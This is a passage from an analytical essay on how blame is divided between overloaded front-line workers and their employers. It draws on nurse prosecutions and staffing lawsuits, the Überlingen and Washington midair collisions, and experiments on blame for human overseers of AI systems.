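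The prosecutor said that Vaught probably did not mean to kill Murphey but had made "a knowing choice". She used the override deliberately but chose the wrong drug by mistake. Under the path model, observers should therefore judge whether she could have noticed the mistake, and the evidence about overrides only partly shows whether she could have.

Vaught's case is mainly useful here as evidence of how people respond to a hospital's unsafe systems. It does not show that jurors ignore an impossible workload, because the jury does not seem to have heard evidence of one.

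### Who accepted the system explanation

The Nashville jurors heard stronger evidence against the hospital than the English jurors did, but they still convicted Vaught. A state investigator testified that health officials thought Vanderbilt "carried a heavy burden of responsibility", but added that, according to a department lawyer, they could discipline the hospital only for gross negligence.

The jury also rejected the more serious charge of reckless homicide. Evidence about the hospital may have contributed to that decision, but the jurors did not have to explain their verdict. Recklessness requires a person to know about a risk and disregard it, so the jurors may instead have believed that Vaught did not realize she had the wrong drug.

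CMS found fault with the hospital, but this did not protect Vaught from prosecution, and the authorities treated her more harshly after the inspection. The inspection may not have caused the harsher treatment, because the tip that led to it also informed state officials about the death, and the health department did not explain why it changed its mind about her.

Professional organizations objected to the prosecution mostly because they feared its effects. The American Nurses Association warned it could discourage people from reporting errors, and others predicted that nurses would leave the profession. These arguments don't depend on Vaught being blameless. The association also said nurses should be accountable for their own practice. Its position is closer to a just culture, which still allows some blame, than to blaming the hospital instead of the nurse.

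Murphey's relatives later complained that Vanderbilt had not told them what had happened. Barab does not report whether they thought the hospital's drug systems excused Vaught.

The two hospitals treated their staff differently. Leicester kept Bawa-Garba on until her conviction, and two consultants told the tribunal that she was an excellent doctor. Vanderbilt dismissed Vaught soon after the death, so it started by blaming the individual. The public learned about the hospital's part in the death only after an outsider complained.

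Whether people accepted the system explanation seems to have depended at least as much on what they knew and what they had to decide as on whether they worked in medicine. Two of the three tribunal members who suspended Bawa-Garba instead of striking her off were laypeople. Unlike the jury, they knew about the hospital's investigation and could take it into account. High Court and Court of Appeal judges looked at much the same evidence but disagreed about how much weight it deserved.

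Two famous cases are weak evidence of how often an impossible workload protects people from blame, because cases in which prosecutors or employers accept a worker's excuse are less likely to become news. Prosecutors first decided not to charge Bawa-Garba, and if they had kept to that decision, few people would have heard of her. Barab puts deaths from medication errors at 7,000 to 9,000 a year, and very few of them lead to a trial.

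*Beyond Individual Fault* (Pătru, Comănescu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a wider range of research, on legal liability in obstetrics and gynaecology. It concluded that "system context did not consistently displace individual accountability", and that the effect of context depended on the circumstances. One legal specialist did all the screening, without a second reviewer, and selected 40 of the 223 relevant publications to represent the main themes. The review was not designed to measure how often context made a difference, and because it covered only liability, it doesn't show whom ordinary observers blame.

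The researchers propose that anyone assessing liability should first reconstruct what the clinician knew and the conditions they worked in, and only then decide whether the care fell below the professional standard, whether it caused the harm and who was responsible. Bawa-Garba's jury heard about some of the conditions before deciding on her guilt, but the hospital's own report received serious attention only when the tribunal was choosing a sanction.

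Pătru and colleagues apply their approach to several Romanian cases, including one that a Bucharest appeal court decided in 2026. A baby's heart rate dropped during labour at 13:30, and doctors decided on an emergency caesarean. The baby was not delivered until 14:18 and suffered permanent brain damage. The court examined how the hospital had responded and found that the anaesthesia and neonatal teams had acted promptly once called. It therefore attributed the delay mainly to the clinician, while accepting that the hospital could also be liable. Examining the hospital's response strengthened the case against the clinician because it showed that help had been available sooner.

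## Nurse staffing: patient ratios, written objections and lawsuits against hospitals

The judgments in Hadiza Bawa-Garba's case give no figure for how many children one registrar can safely look after, but there are such figures for hospital nurses. Researchers have compared the number of patients per nurse with death rates, California limits that number by law, and lawyers have used a hospital's own staffing records against it. Most of this evidence is about liability, and there is much less on whether ordinary people blame a nurse less for being overloaded.

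### More patients per nurse, more deaths

In 2002 Linda Aiken, a nursing researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, surveyed 168 hospitals in the state. The risk of dying after surgery rose 7% for each patient above four assigned to a nurse, according to CBS News' *Nurse Shortage A Health Hazard?*. *Nurses4All* (Muir, 2026), a study from the same university, reports that across 132 Pennsylvania hospitals, each additional patient per nurse was associated with 8% higher odds of death in hospital. Average workloads on general wards ranged from three to nine patients per nurse, but nurses mostly put the safe limit at four or five. Muir's team estimates that a limit of four would prevent more than 3,000 deaths a year in the state.

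In the invented case, the nurse has eight patients instead of four. If the 8% increase compounds with each extra patient, the odds of death rise by about 36%. On a ward where 3% of patients would otherwise die, about 4% would die. This estimate is rough because Muir compared hospitals' average workloads, not workloads on single nights.

Hospitals with few nurses may also be worse in other ways, and Muir acknowledges that her study can't prove causation. Jack Needleman and colleagues reduced this problem in a 2011 study by comparing nearly 198,000 patients within one American medical centre. Each shift that fell at least eight nursing hours below the hospital's target raised a patient's risk of death by 2%, according to UCLA Health's *Risk of hospital patient mortality increases with nurse staffing shortfalls, study finds*.

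*Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay* (Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues, 2026) studied 82 wards in Japan. The researchers counted patients as understaffed if they received less nursing time than was usual for their ward, and matched them with similar patients who received at least the usual amount. Of the understaffed patients, 3.1% died in hospital, compared with 2.8% of the others. There was no clear difference for evening and night shifts alone. But the understaffed patients received only about 10% less nursing time, so the study can't show what happens on a night when a ward has half its usual nurses.

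These results matter more for judging the hospital than the nurse, because managers who know this research can foresee that thin staffing will cause extra deaths over many shifts. They can't foresee which patients will die because of it, and nobody can identify those patients afterwards. In the Japanese study, 905 of the 28,846 patients exposed to understaffing died, compared with 807 in the matched group. Even if understaffing caused all 98 extra deaths, about nine in ten of the 905 would have died anyway.

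Managers may also say that they had no nurses to hire. *Cost-effectiveness of eliminating hospital understaffing by nursing staff*, an English study, attributes some understaffing to unfilled vacancies and some to hospitals choosing to limit how many nurses they employ. Muir argues that Pennsylvania has enough nurses but too few who will work under current conditions. She estimates that a limit of four patients per nurse would save hospitals over $300 million a year through shorter stays and lower staff turnover. But she had no figure when a listener asked how many more nurses the hospitals would need, so it is unclear whether the savings would cover the extra wages.

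### Legal limits and accreditation

A manager may dispute a nurse's impression that she was too busy, but when the law limits the number of patients per nurse, an observer only has to count both to check for a breach. California was the first American state to introduce such limits. In January 2004, according to CBS News, a registered nurse there could care for at most six patients, with lower limits of four in an emergency department and two in critical care.

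If the invented ward had been in California that month, giving one nurse eight patients would have broken the rule. The hospital would have been responsible, because it decides how many nurses to employ and how many patients to admit. Someone who knew nothing about nursing could see this. Managers can more easily dismiss a voluntary standard as just a goal. England has national staffing guidelines, but hospitals face no direct legal or economic consequences for ignoring them, according to *A Delphi-based framework for optimizing nurse staffing in Chinese hospitals*.

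Hospital associations have opposed nurse-to-patient ratios set by law. An American Hospital Association spokeswoman told CBS News that "mandating a number doesn't make those nurses appear". New Jersey's association objected that a fixed ratio can't account for how experienced the nurses are or how many support workers are on duty. Kaiser Permanente hired about 3,000 more nurses to meet California's rule, so the objection about finding nurses is weaker for large employers.

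The second objection also implies a danger for nurses, because an observer who relied on the ratio alone might conclude that a nurse within the legal limit had no excuse. A nurse with six patients may be within that limit, but two of them could deteriorate at once. Kay Van Wey, a malpractice lawyer, warns in Attorney at Law Magazine's *Unsafe Nurse Staffing Exposed* that a unit can look fully staffed on paper and still be unsafe.

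The newest national requirement on nurse staffing, the Joint Commission's National Performance Goal 12, does not set a numerical patient ratio. It took effect in January 2026. The Joint Commission accredits American hospitals, and a hospital that loses its accreditation may no longer be able to bill Medicare. The Joint Commission's *Health Professional Resource Management* states that a hospital's leaders must ensure there are enough qualified staff and that a nurse executive must direct the staffing plan. Hospitals must also have a registered nurse on duty at all hours, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *‘Defining moment’ for nursing*.

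The law firm Dinsmore, in *Joint Commission Mandates Nurse Staffing as National Performance Goal for 2026*, expects Goal 12 to standardize staffing levels nationally. That seems unlikely without a ratio, since hospitals can disagree about what is adequate. After the missed alarm, the goal would make it easier to identify who was in charge of the staffing plan, but lawyers could still argue about whether eight patients was too many. It could also direct blame at the nurse executive. If the executive doesn't control the budget, observers would be blaming another individual for a workload that someone else had made unavoidable.

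### Taking an assignment under protest

Nurses can also document their workload themselves, using forms that nurses' unions in the United States supply, often called "assignment despite objection" forms. The nurse records the number of patients and staff, names the supervisor she warned, and states that she is taking the assignment under protest. Managers who receive the form can't later claim they didn't know about the problem. But the nurse still has to care for the patients, and the form alone doesn't prevent anyone from suing her.

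A written objection may not protect a nurse's job. Alison Goodman, a nurse at Wesley Medical Center in Wichita, Kansas, repeatedly filed complaints about unsafe staffing and gave her reports to a lawyer who was suing the hospital. Wesley dismissed her and told CBS News it did so because she had breached patient confidentiality.

A written objection could reduce or increase blame for the nurse. It shows that she was reluctant, and in the hijacking experiments people held a reluctant man less responsible than a willing one. But it also shows that she foresaw the danger and took the patients anyway, so an observer who thinks she could have refused might blame her more.

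Texas law gives nurses more protection through a procedure called safe harbor. Registered nurses have been able to use it since 1997, and in 2021 Texas was one of two states to offer it, according to the Texas Board of Nursing's *SHNPR Resource*. The board's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the steps. A nurse who believes an assignment would violate her duty to her patients tells her supervisor so in writing, before she starts or when the assignment changes. If patients need her immediately, she can say it aloud and the supervisor must write it down. She completes a fuller account before going home. A committee made up mostly of nurses then decides whether the assignment violated her duty. The supervisor who gave the assignment can appear before the committee only as a witness.

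The invented nurse could invoke safe harbor when her colleague calls in sick and her load doubles. When staffing is short, the board usually expects the nurse to do the work while she waits for the committee's decision. She should refuse if, for example, the assignment involves fraud or she lacks the basic skills for it. Van Wey goes further and advises nurses to refuse impossible assignments.

If the nurse then misses the alarm, the hospital cannot punish her for making the request, and the board cannot discipline her for working the shift. The protection doesn't cover anything she did before the request, or conduct unrelated to it. It also doesn't affect civil or criminal liability, so the patient's family could still sue her, and a prosecutor could still charge her, as prosecutors charged Bawa-Garba and RaDonda Vaught.

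A jury might never learn what the committee decided, because its proceedings are confidential and lawyers can't introduce them as evidence in a nursing liability suit (Public.Law's *Tex. Occ. Code Section 303.006* reproduces the statute). If the committee found that no nurse could have looked after eight patients safely that night, its finding would be a strong workload cue, because it would come from people who do the same job, as the substitution test requires. But the finding would go to the hospital's managers, not the jury, and the managers can reject it if they record their reasons.

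### Shirley Keck's lawsuit

Goodman's former employer, Wesley, was the defendant in the best-known American lawsuit over nurse staffing. On Sunday, 8 February 1998, Becky Hartman took her 61-year-old mother, Shirley Keck, to Wesley's emergency room. A doctor diagnosed pneumonia and admitted her. According to CBS News, she actually had heart failure, which was filling her lungs with fluid. Her breathing got worse over several hours. Hartman rang for help, but nobody came. Keck stopped breathing. Staff resuscitated her, but she had brain damage and could no longer walk or talk. She died four years later.

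The floor had 42 patients. CBS News reports that two registered nurses and two aides were looking after them, fewer than half the staff the hospital's guidelines required. Curtin, in *Ethics case study*, reports three registered nurses, when the hospital's standard called for five, plus two licensed practical nurses, who have less training. Keck's lawyer claimed that one nurse could have as many as 20 patients.

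Records that Keck's lawyers subpoenaed showed that the hospital had missed its own staffing standards on 51 of the 59 days before the incident. This was probably more damaging than the figures for that Sunday, because a hospital can blame one bad night on illness or a sudden rush of patients, but such frequent shortfalls look deliberate. A staffing supervisor also testified that administrators had warned about the cost of extra nurses, and a staff nurse handed over documents in which colleagues had raised concerns about patient safety. These written objections helped the case against the hospital, even though they had not led it to provide enough staff.

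Wesley argued that the unit was safely staffed at all times. It also described itself as the victim of a nationwide nursing shortage, according to Gorrie and Delegal's *Failure to monitor oxygen levels leads to brain damage*. These arguments are in tension, because a hospital with enough nurses doesn't need to blame a shortage. In the path model's terms, Wesley was using the shortage to argue that it lacked the capacity to do better. Lynda Nemeth, a risk manager at a Connecticut hospital, rejected that argument in her comments for Gorrie and Delegal, because a hospital that can't staff its beds can close some of them.

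Wesley also blamed Keck's doctors, according to Curtin. If CBS News is right about Keck's illness, the first diagnosis was wrong, so the accusation had some basis. But a wrong diagnosis doesn't explain why nobody came when she was struggling to breathe, and a doctor had ordered careful monitoring. The hospital was trying to shift blame from itself to individual doctors. Bawa-Garba's defence did something similar when it criticized Isabel Amaro, the agency nurse.

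The family first sought $10 million. After the court granted a motion on punitive damages, Wesley offered $2.7 million on condition that the family kept quiet. Keck's side refused, and the hospital dropped the condition. The next day the story was on the front page of the local newspaper. The hospital still maintained that its staffing had been safe, according to News On 6's *Probe* (2000).

Wesley settled rather than risk a trial, so no jury decided whether it was at fault. Journalists sometimes describe the outcome as a victory in court, as when ABC News' *Nursing Shortage* reported that the family sued and "won $2.7 million". Curtin contrasts the amount with a median malpractice settlement of about $125,000 in 2010, but that median includes much less serious injuries. Keck needed care around the clock, which would have made the claim expensive however much anyone blamed the hospital.

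Keck never made a claim against the nurse, but part of the case against the hospital was that she had failed to tell the doctor that Keck was getting worse. Under vicarious liability, the hospital would have had to pay for her negligence as well as its own. Nemeth thought the nurse had clearly failed to monitor Keck properly. She added that a nurse who couldn't cope had a duty to report it up the chain of command, but didn't know whether this nurse had tried. A written objection from that evening would have settled the question. Not having one can count against a nurse, even if she was too busy to write it.

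Curtin expected more cases in which executives, not nurses, would have to answer for staffing. More recently, Van Wey argued that hospitals that understaff on purpose have faced "remarkably few consequences".

### Nursing homes that families could not sue

If the threat of lawsuits gives employers a reason to hire staff, removing it should reduce staffing. Researchers could test this because most American states gave nursing homes some immunity from lawsuits during the COVID-19 pandemic. Jill Horwitz and colleagues published their results in June 2026, based on staffing records from 13,205 nursing homes between January 2018 and March 2023, according to CIDRAP's *Nursing-home study finds reduced staffing in those in states giving them immunity*.

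The researchers compared staffing changes in states that granted immunity with changes over the same period in states that didn't, so any fall that the pandemic caused everywhere would cancel out. Homes with immunity cut total staff hours by about 2.5% relative to the others. For the average home, this was 7.9 hours a day, or 5.2 minutes per resident.

Almost all of the drop in nursing home staffing was among nursing assistants, who do most of the hands-on care. Their time per resident fell by about 2%, while registered nurses' time barely changed. The drop grew after the tort immunity laws passed and peaked about a year later, according to epocrates' *Tort immunity tied to lower nursing home staffing* (2026). Horwitz and colleagues suggest that administrators had less incentive to search for staff when workers were scarce and expensive.

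*State Adoption of Nursing Home Immunity From Legal Liability During the COVID-19* (Nadash, Miller and colleagues, 2021) found that whether a state adopted immunity was related to its unemployment and ideology. Unemployment can also affect how easily a home finds aides, so differences between the states' job markets might account for some of the gap. The study didn't measure whether residents' health suffered, and the result may not apply to hospitals, according to HealthExec's *Connection uncovered between liability protections and downsizing decisions*.

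Even so, the study is some of the best evidence that liability affects how many people an employer puts on a shift. It doesn't show what would happen if families could sue the aides but not the home, because the laws were meant to protect staff from lawsuits as well. It also doesn't show whom anyone blamed, since an administrator may stop looking for aides because a lawsuit is no longer likely, whatever the residents' families think of the home.

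Elizabeth Todd, a lawyer for a family suing a North Carolina nursing home, told Texas Public Radio (2021) that homes could use "their own understaffing, their chronic understaffing" as a shield against liability. An impossible workload excuses an overseer because someone else chose it. Todd objected that the law also excused the people who had chosen that workload.

### Did anyone blame the nurse less?

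In the Keck case, Hartman seems to have shifted her blame from the nurses to Wesley's managers. At first she was furious with the nurses, but by the time CBS News interviewed her she was campaigning with them for better staffing. She told ABC News that she had wanted the managers to see what "their decision to run the hospital shorthanded" had done to her mother.

Hartman remembered that everyone on the ward had seemed tired and overworked. If she noticed this at the time, it did not stop her from blaming the nurses. Learning that the hospital had missed its own standards for weeks may have changed her mind. But she is only one person, and her family had also sued the hospital, with a lawyer whose case depended on its staffing decisions.

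Readers of Curtin's article, many of them apparently nurses, disagreed about the case. One wrote that even with short staffing, ignoring Keck's symptoms was "nothing short of nursing malpractice". Others replied that nobody can be in two or three places at once. One defended the nurse by arguing that the family would have sued her if the workload hadn't been too high. That argument confuses liability with blame, because whatever the family thinks of the nurse, it has good reason to sue the hospital, which can pay. Some readers accused a critic of not having read the whole article. If they were right, that critic may have missed the figure of 51 days out of 59, so the comments don't show how people respond to a strong workload cue.

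Lawyers who advise emergency physicians expect jurors to react badly when a doctor writes in a patient's chart that short staffing caused a mistake. Kusterbeck interviewed several of these lawyers for *Documenting Understaffing Could Sound Like Blame-Shifting to a Jury*. Kenneth Rashbaum said that jurors dislike notes that blame other people or the hospital, and that such notes "generally doom the defense". Joshua Gajer had never seen one help a defendant. In his experience, they suggest that the doctor knew something had gone wrong and was preparing an excuse, which can increase the amount a jury awards.

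If these lawyers are right, a note about understaffing can increase the blame on the hospital without reducing the blame on the doctor. Mock jurors already hold corporations to a higher standard than individuals, and a patient's lawyer can read the note aloud as proof that the hospital was short of staff.

The advice comes from lawyers' experience, not from an experiment, and their cases may be unusual. If patients' lawyers are less likely to sue a doctor whose workload was obviously impossible, defence lawyers would seldom see a note that worked. One of their reasons also has more to do with protecting the hospital than the doctor. Peter McCool warned that a note about staffing could bring the hospital into the lawsuit, which an overloaded doctor might welcome. Jurors may also expect more of a doctor, whom Gajer says they see as "captain of the ship", than of a nurse with no say over the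 roster.

Another difference is that Wesley's nurses in the Keck case had raised their concerns with the hospital before anyone sued, and the patient's lawyers used their notes against the hospital. The doctors Kusterbeck describes write their notes after the harm, in the injured patient's chart, to defend themselves. Jurors could reasonably trust a warning more than a note written in self-defense, even when both contain the same staffing figures.

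Gajer recommends that doctors record only facts, such as when they asked a nurse to draw blood and when it was done. Jurors can then work out that the department was short of staff. He suggests raising wider concerns with a safety or peer review committee, partly because patients' lawyers generally can't obtain its records. That may be sound advice for winning a lawsuit, but it would leave jurors with less evidence that the hospital knew about the problem.

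## Air traffic controllers left to work two positions

After an air accident, government investigators collect the rosters, radar data and voice recordings themselves and publish what they find, whereas in the lawsuits over nurse staffing, what people learned about a nurse's workload depended on which records the lawyers could obtain. An air traffic controller must watch many aircraft at once and notice when two are getting too close, much as a reviewer of software agents must notice the one that is going wrong. In two collisions, near Überlingen, Germany, in 2002 and near Washington in 2025, one controller was covering work that at least two people could have shared.

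### The night shift in Zurich

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet flying from Moscow to Barcelona collided with a Boeing 757 cargo jet over Germany, killing all 71 people on both aircraft. The Swiss company Skyguide controlled that airspace from Zurich. The main account of the night is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation bureau.

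Two controllers were on duty. At about 23:15 local time, after traffic had thinned out, one went to a lounge to rest, a break that normally lasted until early morning. The other, Peter Nielsen, took on both controllers' jobs and some of the supervisor's. An assistant stayed with him but was not qualified to direct aircraft.

Technicians working on the control room's systems that night had switched the radar to a fallback mode, which removed the visual warning that two aircraft were about to come too close. Nielsen did not realize this. The technicians also wanted to switch off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres. Nielsen refused at first, but agreed a few minutes later when a departing system manager asked again and told him the lines would be back in about 15 minutes. The backup telephone system turned out to have a fault.

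Neither controller had known that a delayed Airbus would be landing at Friedrichshafen, a small airport that Zurich also served. Nielsen had to guide it from a second workstation, which had its own radio frequency and a radar screen set to a different scale. He tried several times to phone the airport's tower but couldn't get through. Meanwhile, the Tupolev and the Boeing were approaching each other at right angles.

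| Local time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 23:30:11 | The Tupolev's crew report that they are at 36,000 feet, the height the Boeing has just reached. The two are still about 64 nautical miles apart, and Nielsen does not notice the conflict. |
| About 23:33:00 | The visual warning would have appeared on both of Nielsen's screens. |
| 23:33:24 | A warning alerts a controller in Karlsruhe, Germany. Staff there try eleven times to phone Zurich but cannot get through. |
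| 23:33:49 | The last moment at which an ordinary descent would have kept the aircraft the required distance apart passes. |
| 23:34:49 | Nielsen tells the Tupolev to descend. |
| 23:34:56 | Automatic collision-avoidance systems on board tell the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's pilot obeys, while the Tupolev's crew follow Nielsen and keep descending. |
| 23:35:00 | An audible warning goes off in the Zurich control room, but nobody hears it. |
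| 23:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report their descent. The Airbus is calling on the other frequency, and Nielsen misses the report. |
| 23:35:32 | The aircraft collide. |

Nielsen had seen the Tupolev start to descend, thought he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus. The onboard systems did not send their instructions to the ground, so he did not know that the Boeing was descending too.

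### Three aircraft and one controller

Nielsen was handling only three aircraft. The BFU thought that one controller could generally have managed them safely, and Nielsen did not call his colleague back because he thought so too. But the BFU also concluded that he could not carry out all his tasks safely that night. Both conclusions can be right, because three aircraft are much harder to manage on two screens and two frequencies, with a broken telephone and technicians in the room.

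The number of aircraft would therefore have been a misleading sign of workload. Skyguide's manual offered a better one, since it required a controller guiding an approach to give it undivided attention. The investigators inferred that the situation needed at least two controllers. This standard is comparable to the limit of four patients per nurse in the invented case, but an observer would have to read the manual to know about it.

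Nielsen also made mistakes that the workload does not fully excuse. He had not read the notices about the technical work, although his schedule allowed time for it. He gave priority to the Airbus when a short, earlier instruction to the Tupolev would have removed the danger. When he finally warned the Tupolev's crew, he told them the other aircraft was on their right, but it was on their left.

Some of this would be excusable under a substitution test, because letting a colleague rest was normal practice in Zurich and most of the controllers interviewed there did not fully know what they lost in the fallback mode. The notices would not have helped much, since they did not mention the telephones or explain that the visual warning would disappear.

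In an earlier incident, in May 2001, two aircraft came too close to each other while Nielsen was working alone. Swiss investigators attributed it partly to his misjudgement, but the lack of a second controller had made matters worse. Someone could count this incident against him or treat it as a warning to his employer. Skyguide held a 30-minute debriefing and added a bar to its radar screens to help controllers judge distances. On the night of the collision, the fallback mode removed that bar as well.

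### What Skyguide's managers knew

Skyguide had once scheduled three controllers for each night shift, so that two could work while the third rested. When it was short of staff, it cut the shift to two, but controllers kept taking long rests, which left one person working alone. The arrangement was never official, but the BFU found that management had known about it and tolerated it for years, much as Shirley Keck's hospital had kept running below its own staffing standards.

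Skyguide had written rules for working with a single controller during the day, which required a supervisor to monitor the traffic and a colleague to be available nearby. At night, the lone controller was also the acting supervisor, and his colleague was out of earshot. The Swiss authorities had already expressed concern about the daytime practice after two near misses, and Skyguide's Zurich centre had replied that other countries did the same.

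Managers had also planned the technical work in advance, so they had time to prepare for it, but nobody told the company's risk manager or the neighbouring control centres. Skyguide had assigned a technical expert to support the controllers that night, but nobody explained this to Nielsen, who thought the expert was another technician.

The investigators listed two immediate causes: Nielsen noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended despite their onboard system's instruction to climb. The systemic causes they listed included management's failure to keep every workstation staffed at night, its tolerance of the rest arrangement, and incomplete and partly contradictory international rules on the onboard systems. The investigators did not assign blame, because German law tasked them only with preventing future accidents.

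### First the pilots, then the controller

The day after the collision, Swiss controllers said the Russian pilots had been slow to react to orders to descend, according to PBS News Hour's *Midair Collision Over Germany Kills At Least 71* (2002). The flight recorders contradict this. Nielsen's first instruction took almost eight seconds to say, and the pilot pushed the control column forward as Nielsen was finishing. The crew did not reply by radio until Nielsen repeated the instruction, which may have made them seem slow.

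Vitaly Kaloyev, an architect from the Russian region of North Ossetia, had lost his wife and two children in the collision. In February 2004 he stabbed Nielsen to death at his home near Zurich. Kaloyev said he had wanted an apology. Investigators published their final report three months later, but in July 2003 they had already recommended that Zurich keep at least two controllers on active duty at all times.

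A Swiss court sentenced Kaloyev to eight years in prison, which a higher court reduced to five years and three months. He went home in 2007. Many people in North Ossetia welcomed him as a hero, and he later became a deputy minister there. Those who welcomed him may have sympathized with his loss without thinking that Nielsen deserved to die. One bereaved father's crime is weak evidence of how most observers divide blame, but it shows how much worse the consequences of blame can be for a person than for a company.

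Some coverage of the final report also focused on individuals. Swissinfo's *Crash report blames controller and Russian pilots* put the individuals in its headline, although the article began by calling Skyguide partly to blame. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* described Skyguide as the most widely criticized party and reported that the company had accepted criticism of its training and safety management. Readers of the two articles could have formed quite different ideas of who was at fault.

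### The trial of Skyguide's employees

Swiss prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees with negligent homicide. In September 2007 a court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four of them and acquitted the other four. The court gave three managers suspended prison sentences and fined the fourth person convicted.

The evidence made it easier to hold managers responsible here than in many hospital cases. They had known for years that one controller worked alone at night, so they could foresee that nobody would be there to catch that controller's mistakes. Specific people were also in charge of the rosters and of planning the technical work, so prosecutors could charge them instead of criticizing "the system" in general. If Nielsen had gone to rest and his colleague had stayed, the colleague would have had the same screens, telephones and unexpected Airbus, so the danger did not come from a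 single controller's choice.

Under the path model, the managers had both the obligation and the capacity to staff the control room safely, at least on that night. Even if they had an excuse for the general shortage of controllers, two controllers were already on the roster, and managers could have told both to stay until the technicians had finished.

The verdict is still weak evidence that blame shifted from the controller to his managers, because Nielsen was dead and prosecutors might have charged him too if he had lived. The trial shows that a court can punish managers for an overseer's working conditions, but not that doing so protects the overseer. By contrast, the jury in Hadiza Bawa-Garba's case could convict only front-line staff, because prosecutors had not charged anyone else.

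In 2006 a German court ruled that Germany was also liable and had to compensate the Russian airline, because it had let a Swiss company control German airspace without a valid agreement. The government was held liable even though few people would have blamed it for Nielsen's workload.

### Twelve aircraft near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. One controller in the airport's tower was directing both airplanes and helicopters, jobs that the tower could assign to two people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published its final report a year later. Its chairwoman presented the analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026).

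In the 20 minutes before the collision, the controller was handling between 7 and 12 aircraft at a time. He told investigators that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" about 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, when he had ten aircraft. He thought about asking for the two positions to be split, but a helicopter left the area and the traffic seemed manageable again. About 90 seconds before the collision, he was handling seven airplanes and five helicopters. A separate helicopter controller would have taken the helicopters. In the last two minutes, he and the pilots exchanged 29 radio messages.

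Investigators concluded that working both positions had impaired the controller's performance, and that the tower should have separated them at the time. A separate helicopter controller might have noticed the danger sooner and given the crew a better warning. But some controllers at the airport preferred the combined arrangement because they did not have to coordinate with a colleague, so the workload, though heavy, did not seem impossible to everyone who did the job.

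The tower had enough staff that night to split the two positions. The supervisor, who was responsible for that decision, told investigators there had been no need because there was only one helicopter at a time, but the traffic records contradict his account. He had been supervising for more than two hours without a break, and the investigators thought that this and his complacency had probably made him less alert. Controllers had a right to regular breaks but supervisors did not, so the organization contributed to his lapse too.

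The investigators also criticized the controller. About 20 seconds before the collision, after an automatic alert, he asked the helicopter's crew whether they could see the jet and told them to pass behind it. He should have given both crews a safety alert that included the other aircraft's position and an instruction, such as to climb or turn. Homendy explains that asking a question took less mental effort than composing such an alert, which matters when someone is overloaded. But the investigators concluded that a standard alert could have prevented the collision. They also criticized his assistant for writing down helicopter details when she should have been watching the traffic.

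The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), however, begins its statement of probable cause with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control. The FAA had placed a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and failed to review the route regularly. It also relied too much on pilots to see and avoid each other, and it had not acted on repeated concerns from tower staff. Like the nurses' written objections, these warnings made it harder for the organization to claim it didn't know.

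Further down, the statement lists the helicopter crew's failure to keep clear of the jet, the tower team's poor performance under a high workload, and the Army's failure to tell pilots about errors in their altimeters. In the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), Homendy said the conditions for the collision had been "in place long before the night of Jan. 29." She was describing how the danger arose, and her agency still counted the performance of the crew and the tower team among the causes.

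### Early reactions and later inquiries

On the night of the Washington collision, President Donald Trump asked on social media why the helicopter had not climbed, descended or turned, and why the tower had not told its crew what to do. The next day he suggested, without evidence, that diversity programmes at the FAA had lowered hiring standards. Investigators later found that everyone working in the tower was qualified.

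Some journalists looked beyond individuals early on, reporting within a day that staffing at the tower was described in an internal FAA document as "not normal" for the time and the amount of traffic. They were right that one controller was covering two jobs, but readers could easily have concluded that nobody else was available. According to Homendy, the tower was below its overall staffing target but had enough people on duty. Early accounts can therefore misjudge the organization's part as well as the individual's.

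Eleven months later, a House subcommittee's report emphasized the helicopter crew's missteps, including their failure to follow the controller's instruction to change course, according to The Washington Times (2025). But the NTSB found that the crew never heard the words "pass behind" because someone in the helicopter had briefly pressed a radio switch, which blocked that part of the message. The subcommittee had spent nine months on its inquiry, so taking time does not by itself ensure that investigators give full weight to the organization's part.

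In both accidents, investigators and courts with time and detailed records traced responsibility to managers and agencies that early reactions had often overlooked. Accident investigators may also tend to focus on the organization because their job is to recommend changes, and an agency can redesign a route or a roster more easily than it can prevent every lapse of attention. But they need records to do this. In June 2024, the Washington tower stopped requiring supervisors to write down why they combined the two jobs, and investigators could not determine the reason for combining them on the day of the collision. The NTSB recommended that the FAA require supervisors to record the reason.

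## Experiments on people who oversee AI systems

After the collisions near Überlingen and Washington, some of the earliest accounts blamed pilots, or asked why the controllers had not acted, before investigators had examined the organizations. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, proposed that people often make a similar mistake when automated systems fail, by blaming a human operator who had little control over what the system did. Elish called such a person a moral crumple zone. As EPIC, an organization that promotes ethnography, explains, a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, while the human operator protects the technology by absorbing the blame.

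Elish based the idea on well-known accidents and their press coverage. Such cases can show that operators sometimes take the blame for a machine, but not how often observers would blame them if they knew the facts. If the idea is right, observers will blame the operator more than the operator's control over the machine justifies, and will blame the people who built or deployed the machine too little. Experiments can test both predictions.

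A person who reviews the actions of many AI agents could easily become a moral crumple zone. Because the reviewer has the authority to stop any action, a failure to stop one looks like the reviewer's fault, even if the reviewer had no time to examine it properly.

### How much control the person had

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone. Each participant watched ten 40-second flight videos. In every video the drone ran into a problem, such as bad weather, and a sound signalled that the participant should take over. The participant then had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out actions that it classed as unsafe. Some participants could still choose from all six, while others had four, two or only one.

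In the first nine flights, the AI always left the correct action available. In the tenth, the drone crashed whichever action the participant chose. Participants then rated how responsible they, the AI and its developer were on seven-point scales.

People with one available action felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not clearly differ from one another. People with one action also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and had understood less about the situation. Every group rated the developer similarly. The paper's abstract reports the same for the AI, but in the detailed results, people with one action rated the AI differently from people with six.

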